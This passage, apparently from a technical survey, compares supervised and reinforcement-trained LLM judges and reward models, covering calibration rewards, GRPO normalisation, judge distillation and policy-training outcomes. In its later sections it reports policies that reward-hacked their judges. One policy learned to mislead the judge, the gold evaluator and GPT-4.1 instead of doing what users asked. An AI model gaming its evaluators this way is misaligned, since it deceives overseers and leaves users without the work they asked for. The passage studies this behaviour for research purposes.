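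Explanations reduce the spread in a judge's scores, but that spread was a poor guide to human disagreement even without them. On 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human votes, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's spread and the annotators' was 0.24 to 0.27 without explanations and 0.19 to 0.21 with them. For Llama-3.1-8B scoring single answers, explanations raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.21. So a judge can become much more certain overall and still be less certain about the pairs that divide people than about other pairs. On HelpSteer2's direct comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no correlation, and the order of the answers strongly biased both judges.

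The researchers used existing models instead of training their own judges, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning does. Ni and colleagues come closer to testing this. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without written reasoning, with the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models, which originated in reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The models had between 8 and 671 billion parameters, and each reasoning model had an ordinary counterpart built on the same base model.

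On items that strongly divided annotators, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 9 of 50 comparisons with ordinary chat models. The ordinary models did better with written reasoning than without it in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself wasn't the cause. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely made a significant difference. In a sample of cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed, the researchers judged that R1 usually treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model took their different backgrounds into account.

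Other results are more favorable to the reasoning models. On randomly chosen items, most of which divide people less, their predicted shares were closer to the real ones in 62% of comparisons. On the divided HelpSteer2 items, with no examples in the prompt, their average error was 24 percentage points, between ordinary models' 27 without reasoning and 20 with it.

All three errors are large for this test. It uses divided items on which the minority made up at least a third of the annotators, so a model that always predicted 50% would never be wrong by more than 17 points. The test therefore favours any model that tends to predict even splits. Every kind of model did poorly on HelpSteer2 at the harder task of predicting which items divide people. The average correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.14 for the reasoning models and 0.18 for ordinary models with written reasoning.

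The comparison is also indirect, because four of the five reasoning models are "distilled" versions, which learned by supervised fine-tuning on text from DeepSeek-R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own. R1's reinforcement learning used mostly maths and code, not preference pairs. The results suggest that habits learned on questions with one right answer carry over to questions without one, but they don't measure how much a judge's verdicts narrow when it is trained on people's votes.

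### Rewarding a stated probability

A developer can keep reinforcement learning and change what the judge has to write. Instead of choosing A or B, the judge writes the probability $q$ that an annotator prefers A, as in *Judging with Confidence*, and its loss is the Brier score. For the 60–40 pair, the average loss is

$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2=0.24+(q-0.6)^2.$$

Writing 0.6 gives an average loss of 0.24, and writing 1 gives 0.40. A scoring rule is called proper if the true probability gets the best average score. Reinforcement learning still pushes the judge towards writing the same answer every time, but that answer is now "0.6". After ideal training, its judgements wouldn't vary, and each would contain the split.

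This reward pushes the judge less strongly than a reward for the right verdict, because a slightly wrong probability adds very little loss. Writing 0.7 when the right probability is 0.6 adds only 0.01 to the average loss. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, training would multiply the odds of writing "0.6" rather than "0.7" by only about 1.1, so a judge that started out overconfident would mostly stay that way.

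GRPO's division by the standard deviation can do more damage. Suppose the judge writes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in one group, and each group uses a single person's vote. The table shows each number's average advantage over many groups when 60% of the votes are for A.

| Number written | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.003 | −0.29 |
| 0.6 | +0.007 | +0.09 |
| 0.7 | −0.003 | +0.20 |

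Without the division, 0.6 does best, as it should, but the division makes 0.7 do best. The Brier score works because a judge that favours A loses more when the vote is B than it gains when the vote is A. The division removes most of that difference by rescaling each group to the same spread, so the more common vote dominates and pushes the judge's number well above 0.6. A developer can avoid this by leaving out the division or by using the share of votes as the target.

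*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model give both an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is $p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. For the 60–40 pair, verdict A with 60% confidence would earn 0.36 on average, and verdict B with 40% confidence would earn 0.16.

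Both parts of this reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and lose nothing. Replacing the Brier score with log-loss brings the problem back, even if right answers are still rewarded. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn $0.6-0.673=-0.073$ on average, less than the zero earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works, after suitable scaling, with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, unlike those of log-loss.

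The model Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Some of those paragraphs were removed to create uncertainty.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
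| With the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming to be certain every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training with the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On six other question sets, the error halved but was still large.

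Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained with supervised log-loss to predict whether the answers were right reached 0.07, so calibrated confidence doesn't require reinforcement learning. However, this method requires a second large model.

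HotpotQA questions have one right answer, so the confidence in this experiment represents model uncertainty. The meaning of a preference judge's confidence would depend on the labels. If the label is one person's vote, the best confidence on the 60–40 pair is 60%. If the label is the majority's choice and the judge can predict that choice, the best confidence is 100%. Preferences of 51% and 99% then get the same hard label, and neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the Brier score can recover the split from it. Hahami and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry loss for this and recommend the Brier score, but the Bradley–Terry loss is a log-loss, which is also proper. They also suggest using AI annotators' confidence as soft labels, but that confidence isn't the share of people who agree.

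### Moving a reasoning judge's distribution into a faster model

Z-Reward, the image-judging model of Jin and colleagues, combines both kinds of training. A large teacher reasons before it scores, and a smaller student then learns to give the teacher's score distribution immediately. Both score images on four qualities, including realism and how well the image matches the prompt. Human annotators use a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

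In the first stage, the 27-billion-parameter teacher writes several judgements of each of two images made from the same prompt. After each piece of reasoning, a program averages the possible scores, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. GRPO rewards the teacher when this average is close to the annotator's score, and when the difference between the two images' averages is close to the difference between the annotators' scores. Training also uses two supervised losses, the log-loss on the annotator's score and a direct penalty for errors in the difference.

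Suppose the teacher gives 30% to a score of 3, 50% to 4 and 20% to 5, and the annotator gave 4. The average is 3.9, so the first reward is $1-0.1/4=0.975$. Using the written score instead would lose detail, because averages of 3.8 and 4.2 could both appear as "4". Jin and colleagues found that rewards based on the average produced more accurate teachers.

Suppose 60% of annotators would give an image a score of 4 and the rest would give it 2. The log-loss is lowest when the teacher's probabilities match this split, which gives an average of 3.2. But the first reward depends on the absolute distance between the teacher's average and each annotator's score, and its expected value is highest when the average is 4 (0.80, compared with 0.76 at 3.2). The terms for the difference between images also use absolute distances, so only the log-loss favours keeping the split. How closely the trained teacher's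 probabilities match the split depends on the weights of the terms.

In the second stage, the 9-billion-parameter student receives the image and prompt but not the teacher's reasoning. Training minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's score distribution to the student's, which is supervised learning with soft labels. If the teacher, after reasoning, puts all its probability on 3 half the time and on 4 the other half, the student's loss is lowest when it gives each score 50%. The student can therefore show in one step the variation that appears only across several of the teacher's judgements. This variation comes from the teacher and may not match the variation among people.

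Jin and colleagues tested how often each model ranked two images for the same prompt in the same order as the human scores:

| Training | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| Supervised, on annotators' scores | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| GRPO alone | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| First stage, GRPO with supervised losses | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Second stage, learning from the 27B teacher | – | 88.6% |

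The student nearly matches the teacher and writes one token per score. A 9-billion-parameter student trained instead to reason like the teacher reached 83.1% and wrote about 750 tokens per score. The one-token student was also used to train an image generator. In comparisons over 400 prompts, the share in which people preferred the new images was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the original generator's.

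The test set is internal, and the measures cover only the average scores. Jin and colleagues collected several ratings of each test image, but they don't report whether the predicted distribution is wider for images the annotators disagreed on. They also don't compare the student with one that learned only the teacher's average score, so the student's accuracy could come from having a better teacher, and the distribution may have added little.

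## Supervised and reinforcement-trained judges compared in use

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but during policy training the answers shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose a judge gives answers higher scores just for sounding confident. On a benchmark with few overconfident answers, this might lower its accuracy by two points. In policy training, the policy would learn to sound confident to get higher scores, so the judge's error would affect nearly every answer.

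### Test accuracy and usefulness for training

Best-of-N resembles the benchmark setting because the language model that writes the answers doesn't change. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its test is a good guide to best-of-N results but isn't enough to predict how well a policy will train. It advises developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

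In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

They also explain why some errors do no harm. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer, worth 1, 1% of the time, a mediocre answer, worth 0.8, 30% of the time, and bad answers, worth −1, the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.44. In the simple policies that Shang and colleagues analyse, training raises an answer's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is $0.01\times 1.44\approx 0.014$ for the excellent answer and $0.30\times 1.24\approx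 0.372$ for the mediocre one. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer and can keep favouring it for a very long time.

If a faulty reward model instead gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer's logit starts to shrink, and the excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.020. The policy moves directly to the excellent answer. A benchmark that paired the mediocre answer with a bad one would count the low score as an error, although here it helps the policy improve.

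Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy rarely produces. Shang and colleagues tried an accuracy measure that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse answers still score below the policy's average reward. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still weak.

Judge models show the same gap. *R-Align* (2026) compares RRM-32B, a reinforcement-trained judge from 2025, with the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B. The two had similar accuracy on preference benchmarks, and reward rose steadily when either was used to train a policy. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

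In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models trained better policies, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy. The 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The content of the benchmarks may partly explain why their scores don't always predict policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests agreement with individual users' preferences, claims to match best-of-N and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks do.

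### Judges for creative writing

Raychev and colleagues compared supervised and reinforcement-trained judges in both jobs. Their data come from LitBench, which pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs to serve as the gold evaluator. It outputs a verdict without reasoning, and its verdicts matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

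The gold evaluator then labelled about 21,800 other pairs for training smaller judges, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge learned by supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict, and another learned by GRPO to reason before giving one, with a reward for the right verdict.

On held-out pairs, the reasoning judge matched the gold evaluator more often at every size. Its accuracy varied widely with the training method. At 4 billion parameters, it was right 60.0% of the time before training, 60.7% after STaR, 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, and 83.2% after GRPO.

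The researchers then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. At each step, the current policy writes two stories for a prompt and the judge compares them in both orders. If the verdicts contradict each other, the program drops the pair; otherwise, the policy is updated on it with the DPO loss.

Every ten steps, they saved stories for the gold evaluator to compare, then converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The table shows how far the verdict-only judge's policy led the reasoning judge's policy when each was at its best.

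| Policy | Judge | Lead of the verdict-only judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The policy trained with the verdict-only judge was rated higher in seven of the eight settings. Its lead averaged 126 points across all eight, equivalent to a 67% win rate. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but they come from resampling the gold evaluator's verdicts. Each policy was trained only once, so the intervals don't measure variation between training runs.

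Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. By the end of training they had fallen 130 points from their peak on average, compared with 60 for the others. In a separate comparison, between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's own rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales aren't comparable, only the directions.)

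Even for a single judge, the most accurate version wasn't the best one for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps of its GRPO training. Its accuracy was 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but training with the step 250 version produced the better policy.

One part of the GRPO reward had no effect. To make judges less sensitive to the order of the stories, Raychev and colleagues added a point for each right verdict if most of the judge's verdicts on the pair were right in both orders. Every right verdict in a group therefore earned 2 instead of 1, but, as they acknowledge, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this change of scale. A bonus affects training only if it differs between right verdicts in the same group, as a bonus for good reasons can.

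### What the reversal depends on

We can't tell from the comparison whether reasoning or reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the two changed together. Raychev and colleagues didn't train a verdict-only judge with GRPO, and they tested the reasoning judges trained by imitation or STaR only on fixed pairs.

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained against the untrained reasoning judge peaked at 542 points, compared with 476 for the untrained verdict-only judge. After the judges were trained, the peaks were 803 for the reasoning judge and 961 for the verdict-only judge. This reversal suggests that the training method is responsible, though these are single runs. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that the problem arises because GRPO rewards correct verdicts even when the reasons are wrong, and such reasons may fail on new kinds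 of story.

The rule that drops pairs on which the judge contradicts itself could also play a part, though nobody has tested this. If a judge samples its verdicts and picks story A 60% of the time, it contradicts itself on 48% of such pairs, so many closely matched pairs drop out of training. If GRPO has pushed the judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1, those pairs would stay in, and the policy would learn from preferences hardly better than noise.

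The gold evaluator is a bigger problem because it is a verdict-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, like the judges that came out ahead. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their original models when the stories become unfamiliar. If the gold evaluator and the verdict-only judges revert in the same way, some of the measured lead reflects shared preferences rather than better stories.

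A follow-up with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, was inconclusive. It compared the best policies from two settings on 40 prompts each, and Qwen3-235B chose the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons. It chose that policy in 17 of 40 comparisons where the judges used in training had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 where they had 14 billion.

These figures suggest that the gold evaluator exaggerates the leads. Leads of 135 and 269 points imply win rates of about 69% and 82%. The second judge's rates were 42.5% and 62.5%, and even the upper ends of their 95% intervals, 57.8% and 75.8%, were below the implied rates. The second judge is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so a judge from another family might differ even more.

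No people rated the policies' stories. Some readers would probably have complained about repetition, since 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line when policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters.

### An experiment with the opposite ranking

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on general prompts, in which the reasoning judges performed better. The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it scores an answer from 0 to 9. The verdict-only judges learned to predict its scores through supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate both its written reasoning and its scores, and were then trained with GRPO.

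The judges agreed with the gold evaluator about equally well on fixed answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a verdict-only judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. But every policy trained with a verdict-only judge ended in severe reward hacking, with high scores from its own judge and falling scores from the gold evaluator. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold evaluator.

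But when the researchers read the answers behind these high scores, they found that a policy had learned to mislead the evaluator instead of doing what users asked. This was also reward hacking, and it fooled the judge, the gold evaluator and GPT-4.1, which graded the policy on the public benchmark Arena-Hard v2. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% in creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

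Further tests show that the reasoning judges' success depended on supervised training on the gold evaluator's own reasoning, and that reinforcement learning contributed little. When Liu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and used only GRPO, agreement was still 85.1 at 4 billion parameters and 86.0 at 8 billion, but the policies hacked these judges much as they had the verdict-only ones. After supervised training, GRPO mainly reduced badly formatted output, from 5–10% of judgements to under 1%. Giving a verdict-only judge rubrics written by the gold evaluator raised its agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent the hacking.

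In both experiments, the judges most like the gold evaluator did best. Verdict-only judges did best in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, where the evaluator gives only verdicts, and judges that had copied the evaluator's reasoning did best in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A judge that misses the same flaws as the gold evaluator will train policies that the evaluator overrates. The opposite rankings may therefore reflect differences between the evaluators more than differences in how well the judges train policies that people would prefer.

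### Turning verdicts into rewards

Online DPO can use a judge's verdict directly, but GRPO needs a number for each answer. *RRC*, from August 2026, compares ways of getting that number from a judge. It trains all its judges with supervised learning on HelpSteer3, using the annotators' explanations as examples of reasoning, so the training method stays the same while the reward changes. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, generates eight answers to each prompt.

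The usual reward is the judge's probability that an answer beats one reference answer. Written reasoning tends to push this probability towards 0 or 1, so answers that all beat the reference get nearly the same reward. In a related judge that labels one answer at a time, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9.

The researchers count wins instead. In one version, the judge compares all eight answers with each other, and each win adds 0.1 to an answer's score. This estimates each answer's Borda count within the group, with the judge as the only voter. In the other version, the judge compares each answer with eight "anchors", answers that a fixed reference policy generated in advance. Either version can take a majority vote over eight judgements of each pair. If the first version's results form a cycle, a program looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

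The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | 33.2% | 49.8 | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8% | 48.3 | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins against the other answers | 38.7% | 56.6 | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
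| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 58.1 | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 59.8 | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

Counting wins did better on all three benchmarks. Language models graded the two chat benchmarks, but the MATH-500 problems have checkable answers, so the gain there can't come from a grader's preferences. The extra comparisons don't explain the improvement either, because counting wins still did better when 3-billion-parameter judges made equal numbers of judgements. In that test, averaging probabilities scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and the two ways of counting wins scored 36.4% and 35.8%. The published results don't include error ranges.

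Reasoning made little difference as long as the reward was a probability. Removing the reasoning lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result from 35.8% to 35.1% with the 8-billion-parameter judge and raised it from 31.4% to 32.4% with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

In a consistent ranking of eight answers, the rewards from win counts are always 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0, whether the top two answers are nearly equal or far apart. The win counts therefore can't reflect how much better one answer is than another, although the researchers argue that they do. Even eight equally good answers would get the full range of rewards if the judge ranked them by some irrelevant feature. Anchors partly avoid this, because two similar answers tend to beat the same anchors. That may be why anchors did slightly better, although the researchers credit the stability of the fixed reference policy.

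The crowding of probabilities can't explain why Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges trained worse policies, since online DPO used only their verdicts.

### The compute that judging takes

Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges to write at three lengths:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
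| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked their rewards more severely, so shortening the reasoning to save compute had a price.

A model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, so if a prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens, writing 982 more about doubles the arithmetic. The delay grows much more, because the model reads its input in parallel but writes one token at a time. Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judge and the policy 32 GPUs each, for runs of about 120 hours.

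Training a judge with reinforcement learning also takes more compute. In the same experiments, one pass of supervised fine-tuning through the data took about 80 GPU-hours, and 100 steps of GRPO took about 640. Verdict-only judges needed one or two passes, while reasoning judges needed two or three passes plus 100 to 200 GRPO steps. At those rates, training takes about 80 to 160 GPU-hours for a verdict-only judge and 800 to 1,520 for a reasoning judge.

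The method of using the judge determines how many judgements each prompt requires:

| Method | Answers per prompt | Judgements per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, both orders | 2 | 2 |
| One score per answer | 8 | 8 |
| Comparison with one reference | 8 | 8 |
| Comparison of every pair | 8 | 28 |
| Comparison with eight anchors | 8 | 64 |

Taking eight votes per comparison raises the last two numbers to 224 and 512. With eight answers, anchors save judgements only if there are three or fewer, although *RRC* presents them as the way to save judgements. Yet its training took 10.6 hours with eight anchors and 13.2 hours when comparing every pair, even though eight anchors require more judgements. Preparing the anchors in advance saves the time to write them but not the time to compare them, so the hours may depend on details of the set-up. Liu and colleagues found that training took about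 six times as long with a judge that compared every pair as with one that scored each answer.

A developer could use the same compute for a larger verdict-only judge. For Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. The best reasoning judge for that policy, with 8 billion parameters, led to a peak of 1,507. The 14-billion-parameter judge does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token as the 4-billion-parameter one, but it still writes only a verdict. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, a larger verdict-only judge generally only delayed reward hacking.
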